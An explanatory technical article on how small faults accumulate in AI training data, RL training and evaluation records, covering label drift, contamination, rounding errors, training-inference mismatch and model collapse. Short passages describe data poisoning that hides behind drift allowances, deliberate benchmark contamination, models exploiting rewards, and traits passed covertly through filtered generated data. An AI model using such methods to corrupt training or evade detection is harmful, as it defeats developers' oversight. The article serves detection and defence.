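# Detecting gradual corruption in AI training data and evaluation logs

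## What counts as gradual corruption

Gradual corruption is degradation by small faults that each pass the checks in use but have a combined effect that matters. A large fault, by contrast, usually shows quickly, because a program crashes or a score drops sharply. Faults can enter anywhere in the training pipeline, in which developers collect text, images or measurements, clean and label them, and run a long computation that adjusts a model until its outputs fit the data. They can also enter the evaluation record (the stored prompts, outputs, scores, settings and versions from a test) and the monitoring data that developers collect while a system trains or runs.

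Corruption counts as gradual if each change is within the tolerance of the checks in use and the combined effect of the changes matters for a stated purpose.

A tolerance is the amount of change that a check lets through. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes alarms that engineers at Meta set on the share of non-empty values in each column of their training data. An alarm went off only when the share fell by more than 30%. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) uses a limit, μ, to define gradual change. A change is gradual if D(t, t + ν) ≤ μ at every moment while it lasts, where D(t, t + ν) is the distance between the distribution of the data at time t and the distribution a short period ν later. If ν is a week and μ is the tolerance of a weekly check, no single week's change sets off the alarm, but the distance between the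 start and the end can still grow to μ times the number of weeks.

The purpose matters because the same fault rate can be harmless in one use and intolerable in another. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) proposes failure budgets of one severity-weighted failure per 1,000 requests for credit decisions and 100 per 1,000 for experimental prototypes. These figures are one independent researcher's suggestion, not an industry standard, but nobody can call an effect important without some such threshold.

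Judging the effect also requires a baseline. Shankar and colleagues call a day's data corrupted if a model retrained on it performs worse than a rolling baseline, for instance 5% below the average accuracy of the past seven days. This works for sudden breakage, but if accuracy falls by a tenth of a percent each week, the seven-day average falls with it, and no day's data ever qualifies as corrupted. Measuring accuracy against a fixed baseline reveals gradual corruption.

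Suppose a store holds 100,000 web pages, half labeled "reliable" and half labeled "unreliable". A faulty maintenance job flips 200 labels every week, 0.2% of the store, and nobody repairs them. If the job never flips the same label twice, 10.4% of the labels are wrong after 52 weeks. If it picks labels at random, some flips undo earlier ones, and about 9.4% are wrong.

Now look at the weekly checks:

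- A comparison with last week's copy shows a change of 0.2% every time, well below an alarm level of, say, 1%.
- The share of "reliable" labels stays close to half, because the flips go in both directions.
- An auditor who rechecks 100 random labels in the first week will find no error about four times in five. By December the same audit turns up around ten errors, but chance alone moves that count by about three from one sample to the next, which swamps the weekly rise of 0.2.

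The auditor will notice only by comparing December with January, or with a limit fixed in advance.

Whether a fault counts as gradual corruption therefore depends on both the fault and the checks in place. Once someone adds a check against the original January copy, the flipped labels become an ordinary, detectable fault. A single large error that no check covers may do great harm, but it isn't gradual because it didn't build up from smaller errors.

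### One web page, from download to log

A program might download a page that explains how to convert Fahrenheit to Celsius, and a second program might strip out the layout and keep the text. If an update makes the second program drop some minus signs, −40 could become 40. *Machine Learning Systems for Intelligent Services in the IoT* (2020) compares such preprocessing errors to bugs in code and notes that they can spread through the entire workflow. Errors may also start outside the developer's organization. *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (2023) lists external providers who change how they serve data without considering downstream systems as one such problem. An annotator who later rates the page for accuracy may misread it or the instructions.

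The page then becomes one training item among many. A model is a very large set of adjustable numbers. In each training step, the computer runs the model on a small batch of items, measures the error, and computes the gradient, which gives the direction and strength of the change to each number that would reduce the error. It then adjusts the numbers accordingly. A bad page slightly distorts the gradient in the step that uses it. A faulty chip can also distort the gradient, even when the page is good, and if the chip raises no error signal, the result is called silent data corruption.

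The training step doesn't compare the page with real temperatures. *Effects of Training Data Quality on Classifier Performance* (2026) reports that when experimenters further degraded training data they had already degraded, the classifiers' predictions broke down at the same setting as before (0.75 on the paper's degradation parameter). The breakdown depended on how far the data was from the starting data, whatever the starting data's quality. A baseline that is already corrupt will therefore be mistaken for the truth unless somebody brings in outside evidence.

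Many language models go through a further training stage called reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer, often after a chain of thought (written intermediate reasoning). A grader, which can be a program, a person or another model, scores the output, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. If the grader accepts "40" when the correct answer is "−40" a few times in a thousand, training reinforces the mistake.

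Finally, the developers test the model and log the results. The grader may have changed since the last test, or the log may cut off long chains of thought or record the wrong model version. Developers usually test on hold-out data, which is kept out of training, but Shankar and colleagues point out that an upstream bug is likely to corrupt the hold-out data in a similar way. If the test answers went through the same text-stripping program, the test lists "40" as the correct answer and the damaged model passes.

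A false alarm is one raised when nothing is wrong. Recall is the share of real faults that a detector finds, and precision is the share of its alarms that point to real faults. If 20 days in a year have bad data, and a detector flags 18 of them along with 18 good days, its recall is 90% and its precision is 50%. Engineers at Meta wanted high recall and high precision, and they silenced the 30% alarm because too many of its warnings were false. With gradual corruption, recall is harder to measure than precision because it requires a list of the real faults, including those nobody noticed.

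### Drift, test contamination and poisoning

Drift is any change over time in the distribution of data or measurements, whatever its cause, and much of it is harmless. Webb and colleagues distinguish covariate drift, where the mix of inputs changes, from class drift, where the right answer for a given input changes. A business whose customers grow older on average has covariate drift, but nothing is wrong with its data if its old rules still give the right answer for each customer.

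Corruption can also occur without drift. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Žliobaitė, 2010) excludes random noise from its definition of drift, because the source of the data stays the same. A labelling process that has mislabelled 0.2% of items since its first day has a stable distribution, so even a good drift detector will not flag it.

Test contamination means that test items are present in the training data. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) defines three levels of it: exact copies, paraphrases, and items from the same distribution, such as the other half of a randomly split benchmark. Leaked items can be correct as training material, but they corrupt the evaluation record by raising the score above what an uncontaminated model would achieve. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes routes that involve no ill intent, such as blog posts and solution write-ups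 that preserve the structure of a problem. It also describes the deliberate inclusion of test items to climb a leaderboard.

Contamination becomes gradual corruption when copies and paraphrases trickle in below the threshold of the overlap filter. That seems to be a live risk. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) cites evidence that contamination has increased over time, and argues that even a small contaminated fraction of a trillion-token corpus can substantially compromise an evaluation. (A token is a word or fragment of a word.)

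Data poisoning is distinguished by intent. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines it as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data. Some poisoning is far from gradual. Attacks that degrade a whole model, for example, usually show up in standard performance metrics. But if an adversary had flipped the 200 labels a week, the stored labels would look exactly as they do when a software bug flips them. NIST also describes poisoning that exploits the allowance for drift. Operators retrain some attack detectors for industrial control systems on recent operating data so that the detectors keep up with normal changes in the plant. An attacker can feed in signals that imitate corrupted sensors during retraining, and the detector later misses the real attack.

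### Hard cases

The definition covers only faults, which are departures from what the keepers of a record intend it to hold. Real changes in the world do not count. In an example from Webb and colleagues, a change in tax law also changes the features that mark a compliant taxpayer. A label from before the change was correct at the time and is still an accurate historical record. It misleads only if someone uses it without its date to train a model for today's returns.

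Metrologists make a similar distinction. In its international vocabulary of measurement, the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) defines *instrumental drift* as a change in an instrument's reading that is unrelated to any change in the quantity it measures. Scores can rise in the same way whether a grader grows more lenient or a model improves, but only the first is instrumental drift. Žliobaitė argues that a related distinction, between drift in the inputs and drift in the right answers, isn't essential in practice. That is reasonable for someone designing a learner that must adapt either way. But an auditor needs to know the cause. If the world has changed, the model needs new data, but if the instrument is corrupted, it needs repair, and adapting the model to it makes things worse.

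A deliberate change to a labelling guideline is not corruption either. Suppose annotators marked satire as reliable until June, when a new guideline required them to mark it unreliable. Both sets of labels are correct under their own rules. But if the dataset doesn't record which rule applied, a model trained on all of it learns from contradictory labels. And if annotators switch over one by one, the change will look just like growing carelessness. Reviewers can tell the two apart by checking a dated copy of the guideline, but not from label statistics alone.

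Correcting a benchmark item midway through a series is the hardest case to classify, because whether it counts as corruption depends on how the scores are used. On a test with 500 items, correcting one wrong answer key moves a score by at most 0.2 percentage points, which few people would notice, but twenty such corrections in a year can move it by up to four points. Each correction makes the score a better measure of how good the model is now. But the corrections count as gradual corruption when the scores are used to judge whether the model has improved since January, unless someone rescores the January outputs with the new keys.

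### Four patterns in time

The simplest pattern is a small constant fault rate, and its effect depends on whether the faults affect only new data or the whole store. If 0.2% of each new weekly batch arrives with wrong labels and the older labels don't change, the store stays 0.2% wrong. If the faults affect 0.2% of the whole store each week, errors accumulate to the one-in-ten rate in the earlier example. A reported rate of "0.2% a week" can't be interpreted without knowing which of these it means.

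In a slow ramp, the faults themselves grow. *Towards CRISP-ML(Q)* (2020), a process guide for machine learning projects, gives the example of sensors that get noisier as they age. Žliobaitė notes that the steps can be so small that the change is noticeable only over a longer period. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) adds that the intermediate stages may not be statistically significant. A ramp can also change direction. Electropedia's *drift* (2001), an entry in the international electrotechnical vocabulary, describes instrument drift as generally slow and "not necessarily in the same direction".

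A ramp can also come from a changing mixture. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) distinguishes a smooth change in one data-generating process from a transition during which an old and a new process coexist. A thermometer that reads slightly higher each month is changing smoothly. A fleet in which faulty thermometers replace good ones one by one is a mixture, and its early faulty readings are easy to mistake for random noise.

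Rare, isolated faults leave no trend. Webb and colleagues class a single anomalous example as an outlier and a short run of unusual examples, such as a one-day online sale, as a blip, which some systems ignore by design. This is sensible for shopping data, but it means that a chip that rarely miscalculates can produce errors for months, each of which looks like an outlier or a blip to be discarded.

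The last pattern is a fault that feeds back into later data. Shankar and colleagues describe a release of the Facebook app in which the audio doesn't work. Models retrained on data from that period learn from corrupted audio features, so performance suffers again when engineers fix the audio, because the models have adapted to the fault. Similarly, a model trained on the faulty temperature page could write new pages that give 40 for −40, which a later crawl collects as training data. Restoring the minus sign on the original page would then no longer remove the error.

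## How small errors add up, cancel out or compound

The total effect of many small errors depends more on their signs and on how later steps change earlier errors than on their size. Suppose a process runs for n steps, each of which multiplies the accumulated error by some factor and then adds a new error of size e.

If the factor is 1, old errors stay as they are. The total after n steps is then at most ne, and it equals ne when all the new errors have the same sign.

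When each error has size e and is equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the others, the errors partly cancel. If the total so far is S and the next error is x, the square of the new total is S² + 2Sx + x². The middle term averages to zero because the sign of x doesn't depend on S, and x² is always e², so each step adds e² to the expected square. After n steps the expected square is ne², and the typical size of the total is its square root, e√n.

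If each step multiplies earlier errors by a factor r between 0 and 1, the newest error keeps its full size, the one before it is multiplied by r, and the one before that by r². When every step adds an error of size e with the same sign, the total after n steps is e(1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹) = e(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r), which never exceeds e/(1 − r). If each step instead multiplies earlier errors by a factor L above 1, the total is e(Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1).

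With e = 0.001, the four cases look like this:

| What happens to the errors | Total | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All have the same sign | ne | 0.1 | 1 |
| Signs are random and independent | about e√n | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Old errors shrink (r = 0.9) | at most e/(1 − r) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Old errors grow (L = 1.01) | e(Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1) | 0.17 | about 2,100 |

The square-root rule holds only when errors average zero. If they average b instead, this bias contributes nb to the total while the random part contributes only about e√n, so the bias contributes more once n exceeds (e/b)². If b is one hundredth of e, that happens after 10,000 steps. An attacker can create such a bias by planting documents that all push a model the same way, and a faulty chip can create one by accident. Errors also cancel less when they come in runs. If the sign of the error is random but stays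 the same for k steps at a time, the total is about e√(nk).

The shrinking case needs a factor below 1 at every step, and even then the ceiling may be too high to be useful. In the earlier example of the 100,000 labels, the error shrinks because some random flips undo older ones, and each week the wrong share p becomes 0.996p + 0.002. The ceiling is therefore 0.002/0.004, or 50%, at which point the labels carry no information.

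When old errors grow, the earliest ones contribute most to the total, and random signs help very little. With L = 1.01, random signs make the eventual total about 14 times smaller than if every error had the same sign, but the total grows by that factor in roughly 270 more steps. The formula applies only until some limit stops the exponential growth. If a repair resets the accumulated error to zero, the growth starts over.

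### Rounding and lost updates

Many training systems store numbers in 16 bits to save memory and time. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares the two common formats. Bfloat16 has 8 bits for the exponent, which sets the range of numbers it can hold, and 7 for the fraction, which sets the precision. FP16 has 5 exponent bits and 10 fraction bits. In bfloat16 the next number after 1 is 1 + 2⁻⁷, about 1.0078, and anything less than halfway to it rounds down to 1. Adding 0.001 to 1.0 therefore gives 1.0, and a program that repeats the addition a thousand times ends at 1.0 instead of 2.0.

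Each addition loses 0.001 in the same direction, so the total loss after n additions is 0.001n. No single step looks wrong, because each rounding follows the rules of the format.

Bfloat16 loses updates smaller than roughly 1/512 to 1/256 of the weight, depending on where the weight lies between two powers of two. For instance, a weight of 0.02 doesn't change unless the update is larger than about 0.00006. If the developers lower the learning rate (the multiplier that scales each update) late in training, more updates are lost.

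Numerical analysts have two estimates for the rounding error of n operations. *A Survey of Numerical Methods Utilizing Mixed Precision Arithmetic* (2020) gives the worst-case constant as nu/(1 − nu), where u is the largest relative error of one rounding. For bfloat16, u is 1/256, so the bound becomes infinite at 256 operations. The other estimate is an old rule of thumb, stated in Hallman's *A Refined Probabilistic Error Bound for Sums* (2021), that the error grows in proportion to u√n, which is only about 6% at 256 operations.

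The rule of thumb also assumes that errors have random signs, so it has the same weakness as the random-sign case. The numerical analysts Higham and Mary proved a version of it by assuming that rounding errors are independent and have mean zero. Both assumptions fail for a thousand identical additions, which all produce the same rounding error. *Bias- and Variance-Aware Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis for Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2024) describes Higham and Mary's result and extends the analysis to errors with a non-zero mean.

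There are three usual remedies for lost updates.

- **32-bit master weights.** The system keeps a second copy of each weight in 32 bits, where the next number after 1 is about 1.0000001. It adds updates to this copy and rounds a 16-bit working copy from it at each step. The cost is memory.
- **Stochastic rounding.** The system rounds up or down at random, with probabilities that make the average correct. It rounds 1.001 up to 1.0078 with probability 12.8% and down to 1 otherwise. After a thousand additions the weight is at 2.0 on average, with a typical error of about 0.08.
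- **Compensated (Kahan) summation.** A second 16-bit number stores whatever the last rounding lost, and the next step adds it back. In the example the stored remainder grows to 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003. On the fourth addition the sum passes the halfway point, the weight moves to 1.0078, and the remainder becomes −0.0038.

Stochastic rounding turns same-sign errors into random ones. That is why, as Hallman reports, the square-root bound holds unconditionally with stochastic rounding but is only a rule of thumb with ordinary rounding. *Revisiting BFloat16 Training* (2020) finds that it's enough to use stochastic rounding for weight updates and ordinary rounding everywhere else, and that this adds very little overhead. Compensated summation needs more memory than stochastic rounding but less than a master copy. With Adam, a common update rule that stores two extra numbers per weight, it takes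 8 bytes per weight, which is 33% less than full 32-bit training (12 bytes) and 43% less than 16-bit training with a master copy (14 bytes).

### Token probabilities that multiply

In reinforcement learning, small errors can multiply instead of adding. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, and the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. During training, an inference engine built for speed computes these probabilities as it generates responses, and a training engine then recomputes them to calculate the gradients. Both engines load the same weights, so in theory their probabilities should match.

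If the training engine's probability for every token is 1.001 times the inference engine's, the ratio for a 2,000-token response is 1.001²⁰⁰⁰, or about 7.4. If errors of the same size go up and down at random, their logarithms typically add up to about 0.001 × √2000 = 0.045, and the ratio is off by a factor of only 1.05.

Real engines differ by more than this on some tokens. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared vLLM, a widely used inference engine, with the training engine FSDP. For some tokens, one engine gave a probability of 1 and the other gave 0, even though both used identical weights.

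When every result is rounded, the order of additions can change the total. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) gives an example in a 4-bit format, where (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 equals 3 but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) equals 2. An inference engine handles one token at a time and a training engine handles a whole response at once, so they add the same numbers in different orders and can get different results. The gap is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few selected parts of the network. A tiny numerical difference can change which parts are selected, and then the two engines run different calculations.

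The gradient formula is correct only if the text was sampled from the same probabilities that the training engine differentiates. If the probabilities differ, the update is slightly wrong at every step.

#### How researchers measure the gap

The basic measure of mismatch is the difference between the log-probabilities that the training and inference engines assign to each sampled token. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) shows this difference for each token in one sentence from an answer to a competition maths problem. The log-probabilities match almost exactly for most tokens, but at one position the inference engine continues with "that", whereas the training engine would have ended the clause with a colon. Across whole batches, the average difference is small and the largest is near 1.0, so one engine gives that token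 about 2.7 times the probability that the other does.

Averages hide such tokens. In one run in the same paper, the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, while the averaged KL divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are) stayed nearly flat. This average came from the training engine's own old and new probabilities, so it couldn't directly show a gap between the engines. One of the two KL estimators also adds positive and negative terms, which cancel within a batch. The fault showed up when the researchers looked separately at tokens from better-than-average and worse-than-average answers, because the bias was larger for the worse ones.

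Another measure is the effective sample size, which applies when a program gives each sample a weight w to make up for the mismatch. Swift's software documentation page *training inference mismatch* defines it as 1 divided by the average of (w/w̄)², where w̄ is the average weight. It is 1 if all weights are equal, and 0.5 if half the samples have weight 2 and the others have weight 0, since half the data no longer counts.

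#### Does the mismatch do harm by itself?

Reinforcement learning runs collapse for many reasons, such as badly chosen settings or a reward that models learn to exploit. The zero-mismatch paper isolates the effect of small differences between the log-probabilities computed by the inference and training engines. It introduces VeXact, an inference engine that uses the training engine's own code and fixes the order of additions, so that the log-probabilities match bit for bit. The paper compares two training runs of a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, one using vLLM for inference and the other using VeXact. With vLLM, the training reward reached 0.574, began to fall after step 280 and dropped to 0.255, while with VeXact it kept rising to 0.753. On a held-out maths competition, the final scores were 0.067 with vLLM and 0.534 with VeXact.

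This is the strongest evidence that small numerical gaps can ruin a run, because nothing else differed between the two runs. But the experiments mainly cover maths problems, and the repeats with other random seeds used only a much smaller model.

Marek and Ryabinin got a seemingly milder result when they trained a model of the same size for 800 steps with an inference engine that stored numbers in 8 bits. The run stayed stable without any correction. They also note that published reports disagree. *FP8-RL* (2026) found 8-bit generation stable with a simple correction, but a Microsoft team saw runs diverge even though the team used 16-bit numbers and tried to keep the mismatch small.

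Marek and Ryabinin think a mild mismatch does the same damage as a severe one, but more slowly. When they added artificial noise to the generating model's weights at three increasing strengths, one method collapsed after roughly 160, 80 and 20 steps. That result fits their explanation, but they did not run the long experiments with mild mismatch that would confirm it. This gap matters for gradual corruption because a run that looks stable at step 800 may become unstable by step 8,000.

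#### Why the error can feed on itself

Marek and Ryabinin explain the collapse with a calculation. The gradient of a token's log-probability is its score, and training adds up the scores, each multiplied by a reward. If p_v is the training engine's probability for token v, the average score is Σ p_v ∇log p_v = ∇ Σ p_v = ∇1 = 0, because probabilities sum to 1. So if every answer earned the same reward, there would be nothing to learn, and the expected update would correctly be zero.

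But the tokens come from the inference engine, with probabilities q_v, and Σ q_v ∇log p_v is generally not zero. The expected update then has two parts:

expected update = (average reward) × (average score) + covariance of reward and score

The covariance contains the useful signal. The other part, which Marek and Ryabinin call drift, moves the trained model towards the inference engine's slightly wrong copy of it when the average reward is positive.

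The error compounds because the inference engine receives the new weights after each update, so the copy that the model is pulled towards also moves and is again slightly wrong. A pull towards a fixed target would be harmless, since each step would shrink the error. This may be why language models can learn safely from text that a completely different model wrote long ago, but collapse because of tiny differences between themselves and their own copy.

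Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish numerical mismatch from lag, which arises when the inference engine keeps old weights for a while as training continues. In 40-step runs on small models, an 8-bit inference engine produced a numerical gap that stayed at about 0.02 in log-probability per token, while the mismatch from lag grew by two orders of magnitude.

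Their formula for the lag is close to the fourth case in the table. Let Δ be the distance that the weights have moved since the last synchronization, η the learning rate and g the correct gradient. Then

Δ_next ≈ (I − ηM)Δ + ηg

where I is the identity matrix and the matrix M describes the bias that a given correction leaves behind. In any direction where M has a negative eigenvalue λ, each step multiplies the old error by 1 − ηλ, which is greater than 1. Copying the current weights to the inference engine resets Δ to zero.

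Li and colleagues also found that a large gap does not always do damage. With the 8-bit engine, the gaps over a long response added up to 8.9 in log-probability, which is a compounded ratio of about 7,300. But after they removed the drift, the remaining bias in the gradient was no larger than ordinary noise. A large compounded ratio is therefore not a reliable sign of damage on its own.

### Corrections for the mismatch

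The classic correction, importance weighting, multiplies each token's contribution by p/q, where p is the training engine's probability for the token and q is the inference engine's. If p is 0.02 and q is 0.01, for example, the token's contribution doubles. Since q × (p/q) = p, the average comes out as if the training engine had generated the text.

A few tokens get enormous correction weights. In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured the mismatch in a trained mixture-of-experts model as a factor on each token's odds, p/(1 − p). The factor averaged about 7, but its square averaged 9.2 million. Their bound on the gradient error was more than twenty times as large with exact weights as with no correction.

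Developers therefore cap the weight at a constant such as 2 or 3 (truncation) or drop tokens and responses beyond it (masking). Both bring back some of the bias. Yu and colleagues instead use a cap of 1 + λ(1 − p), where λ is a constant, which is tighter for tokens to which the training engine assigns a high probability p. A large ratio is more suspicious when p is near 1, because the same numerical disturbance barely moves the ratio there. In their tests on three models, this cap gave the best average over five maths benchmarks, although the only evidence so far comes from the method's inventors.

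Results on the simpler caps conflict. In experiments by Qi and colleagues, capping each token's weight only delayed the collapse, whereas masking whole responses kept training stable but learning was slow. In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that capping each token's weight was the only variant that prevented collapse. The two groups used different models and training problems, so neither result shows which cap is better in general.

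Marek and Ryabinin remove the drift directly by subtracting the average score under the inference engine's probabilities. This method, which they call score centering, needs only the engine's 128 most likely tokens at each position. It did best when the engine stored numbers very coarsely. With 8-bit model weights and a 4-bit cache for earlier tokens, it reached 30% accuracy, compared with 12% for capped weights, and every other method ended below 5%.

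It works less well against lag. Li and colleagues trained a small model on arithmetic puzzles with an inference engine that kept its original weights throughout:

| Correction | Accuracy with 8-bit engine | Accuracy with old weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Capped weights | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Capped weights and centering | 46.0% | 32.0% |

Training without mismatch reached 46.5%. Li and colleagues' own method copies fresh weights to the inference engine when the effective sample size falls below one half. On this model, it did no better than the last row (31.7%), but it prevented collapses on a larger model.

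Another approach is to reduce the gap itself. Qi and colleagues switched both engines from bfloat16 to FP16, whose three extra fraction bits make it eight times as precise. This made the mismatch over whole responses about 24 times smaller. On problems that the model could already solve some of the time, training accuracy reached 99%, compared with peaks of 73% and 84% for the uncorrected bfloat16 runs in two software frameworks. Training in bfloat16 and generating text in 32 bits also worked, but generation took nearly three times as long. Reducing the gap also helps after training, because users will run the finished model on an inference engine. Weighting corrects only the gradients, so it leaves the difference between the engines in place.

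Matched kernels go further and remove the numerical gap entirely. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on the chip, and VeXact uses the same kernels for training and inference. However, the fixed order of additions slows computation. For mixture-of-experts models, *FP8-RL* describes router replay, a partial measure with less overhead. The system records which parts of the network the inference engine selected, and the training engine uses the same ones.

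Zhang and colleagues doubt that precision is the whole problem. In their runs the mismatch grew along with gradient noise, and FP16 did not prevent collapse. Cutting the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ kept the mismatch down. They also derive a bound on the gradient error that grows with the square of the response length T. The gap between the two engines' texts widens with each token, so the error at position t is proportional to t, and the sum over all positions is proportional to T². When responses grew from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000, the bound rose by a factor of 9 to 16. Their remedy is to start halving the learning rate after such a surge.

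These findings are compatible with VeXact's. A feedback loop needs an error to amplify and a step size large enough to amplify it, so removing the error or reducing the step size can stop the loop. It is less clear whether a lower learning rate cures the problem or only postpones it. Li and colleagues found that, for lag, the movement of the weights depended only on the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, so a run at half the rate reaches the same point in twice as many steps. But Zhang and colleagues report that their slower run did not simply repeat the faster one at a tenth of the speed.

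### Models trained on model output

Errors can also build up from one model to the next. Suppose a program draws 100 numbers from a normal distribution, fits a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood, draws 100 numbers from that one, and repeats. Each fit estimates the variance as the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. No other point gives a smaller average, so the estimate tends to be slightly too low, and its expected value is 99/100 of the previous distribution's variance. After 100 generations, the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰ of the original, or about 37%.

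Most runs lose more variance than the average suggests, because a few runs keep a high variance and raise the average. In the median run, only about 13% of the original variance is left. Dividing by 99 instead of 100, the textbook correction, keeps the expected variance constant, but the median still falls to about 36% of the original. The centre also drifts, typically by 0.8 of the original standard deviation.

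Rare cases disappear first. Something that occurs once in a thousand items is missing from about 90% of samples of 100. A model that only copies the frequencies in such a sample will never produce it.

Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before it. The rare parts of the distribution disappeared first, followed by much of the remaining variety. Their work made this effect widely known as model collapse.

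Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that the result depends on discarding the old data. In their linear model, the test error grew in proportion to the number of generations when new data replaced the old in each generation, but stayed below a fairly small constant when the new data were added to the old.

A simplified version of the calculation confirms both results. It assumes that each generation's data carries independent noise that shifts the fitted model by a typical amount e.

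- If new data replace the old, each generation adds its full shift to the model before it. The squared error after n generations is ne². This is the random-sign case, and the error itself grows as e√n.
- If data accumulate in equal batches, the nth batch is only 1/n of the total, so it shifts the model by e/n. The squared error is e²(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), which never exceeds about 1.64e².

The bound depends on noise that averages to zero. If each generation adds a small bias b in the same direction, the total bias when old data is kept is b(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which has no upper limit. It grows very slowly, reaching about 5b after 100 generations, compared with 100b when each generation's data replaces the last. Keeping the old data is still much better, but it only slows the buildup of a consistent bias.

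*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) reached a more pessimistic conclusion, also for a linear model. If a fixed share of the training data is synthetic and of low quality, adding more data eventually stops reducing the error. The remaining error is proportional to the square of the synthetic share, so cutting that share from 10% to 1% reduces the remaining error a hundredfold.

The two papers contradict each other less than their titles suggest, because they define collapse differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues count only error that grows without limit, while *Strong Model Collapse* counts error that stops falling. The same process can therefore avoid collapse by the first definition and show it by the second. After 100 generations of accumulation, the squared error is about 1.6e², but the same amount of real data would have reduced it to 0.01e².

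*Context Collapse* (2026) proves for linear regression that replacement makes the error diverge with probability one, not just on average, and that accumulation keeps the expected error bounded even when the inputs change from one generation to the next. This strengthens the case for keeping original data. But all three theoretical results concern linear models, and none of them shows how much a given share of generated text harms a large language model.

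### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Generated data can also pass a trait from one model to another, even when no reader would find the trait in the data. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning. In the set-up described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), researchers give a teacher model an instruction such as "You are obsessed with cats" and have it continue sequences of numbers. They filter out any reference to the trait, then train a student model on the numbers. When asked about its favourite animal, the student sometimes names cats.

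Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and in a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Another group found it in Gemma-3-4B. The effect is hard to detect by checking training data item by item, because each sequence of numbers is harmless and the trait appears only after training on many of them.

Researchers dispute how general the effect is. The 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA, a training method that needs little compute because it adjusts a small set of added numbers and leaves the original weights unchanged. If so, ordinary training on generated data would be much less susceptible. However, the paper's experiments used open models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the explanation remains untested on the GPT models in which the effect was most reliable.

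## Why ordinary checks miss small faults

Whether a fault can be detected depends on which measurements are in use. Bajaj defines detectability as 1 if at least one of these measurements leaves its normal range while the system is failing, and 0 if they all stay within it. Bajaj cites a study of AI agents by Pandey in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation periods while output diversity fell by a factor of 6.5, a drop that a team tracking only accuracy would have missed.

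A fault that the existing measurements miss can last indefinitely if those measurements never change. It is usually found when somebody adds a measurement, when the harm shows up outside the monitoring system, or when a person reads the outputs. Bajaj collected 36 publicly documented failures and classed 19 as silent, meaning that no alarm went off and people found the problem through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. The silent failures included all five evaluation failures and none of the four infrastructure failures. The median time to detection was 2 hours for infrastructure failures and 30 days for evaluation failures.

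These figures are weak evidence. They come from a preprint by one independent researcher, who labelled the incidents herself and treated evaluation failures as silent by definition. They also leave out any incidents that nobody has discovered.

### Missing information and missing checks

Bajaj distinguishes two reasons for a detectability of 0. Blindness is *structural* if no calculation on the available signals could tell the failing system from a healthy one, so detecting the failure requires new information. It is *incidental* if some check would work but nobody has deployed it, so adding that check is enough.

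The lost minus sign from the earlier example can cause either kind of blindness. If every stored copy of the page has passed through the faulty program, the blindness is structural, and someone has to check the original page or convert the temperature independently. If the developer kept the original downloads, the blindness is incidental, because the developer only needs to compare the processed copies with them.

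Bajaj's main example of structural blindness is a bug in TRL, an open-source library from Hugging Face that many researchers use for reinforcement learning on language models. The bug was in a penalty that keeps the trained model close to a reference copy. TRL computes a KL divergence for each token and multiplies it by an importance ratio meant to correct a bias in the estimate. According to Bajaj, each token should have its own ratio, but under one setting TRL used the average ratio of the whole response.

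Suppose a response has three tokens with ratios of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 and uncorrected penalties of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.10. Multiplying each penalty by its own token's ratio gives the correct total, 0.016 + 0.02 + 0.12 = 0.156. Using the average ratio of 1.0 for every token gives 0.14, which is about 10% too low. Both numbers look plausible on a chart. Bajaj reports that the loss fell normally, the reward rose and the benchmark scores looked reasonable. A contributor found the error by comparing the code with a formula published by DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company.

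Bajaj calls this blindness structural because no training measurement could have revealed the fault without the outside specification. But she also writes in her summary of the case that an audit of the per-token ratios would have worked, and the training program already has every number needed for that audit. A programmer could also have run the three-token example and compared the result with a hand calculation. So the blindness was incidental by her definition. The structural label fits only if "available signals" means the loss, the reward and the benchmark scores, but then every fault missing from the usual dashboard would count as structural.

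It's also unclear from her paper which of the two ratios was wrong. Her text implies that the fix replaced the sequence average with the per-token ratio, but the title she lists for the fix, pull request #6594, describes the opposite change. She also cites an earlier DeepSeek paper on mathematical reasoning for the "DeepSeek-V3 specification".

She also writes that the bug corrupted the gradients of any run that used sequence-level ratios, which is too broad. The recipe for sequence-level ratios in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* sets the weight of the KL penalty to zero, so an error in the penalty has no effect. Bajaj doesn't know how many runs the bug affected, and she didn't measure the damage in any of them.

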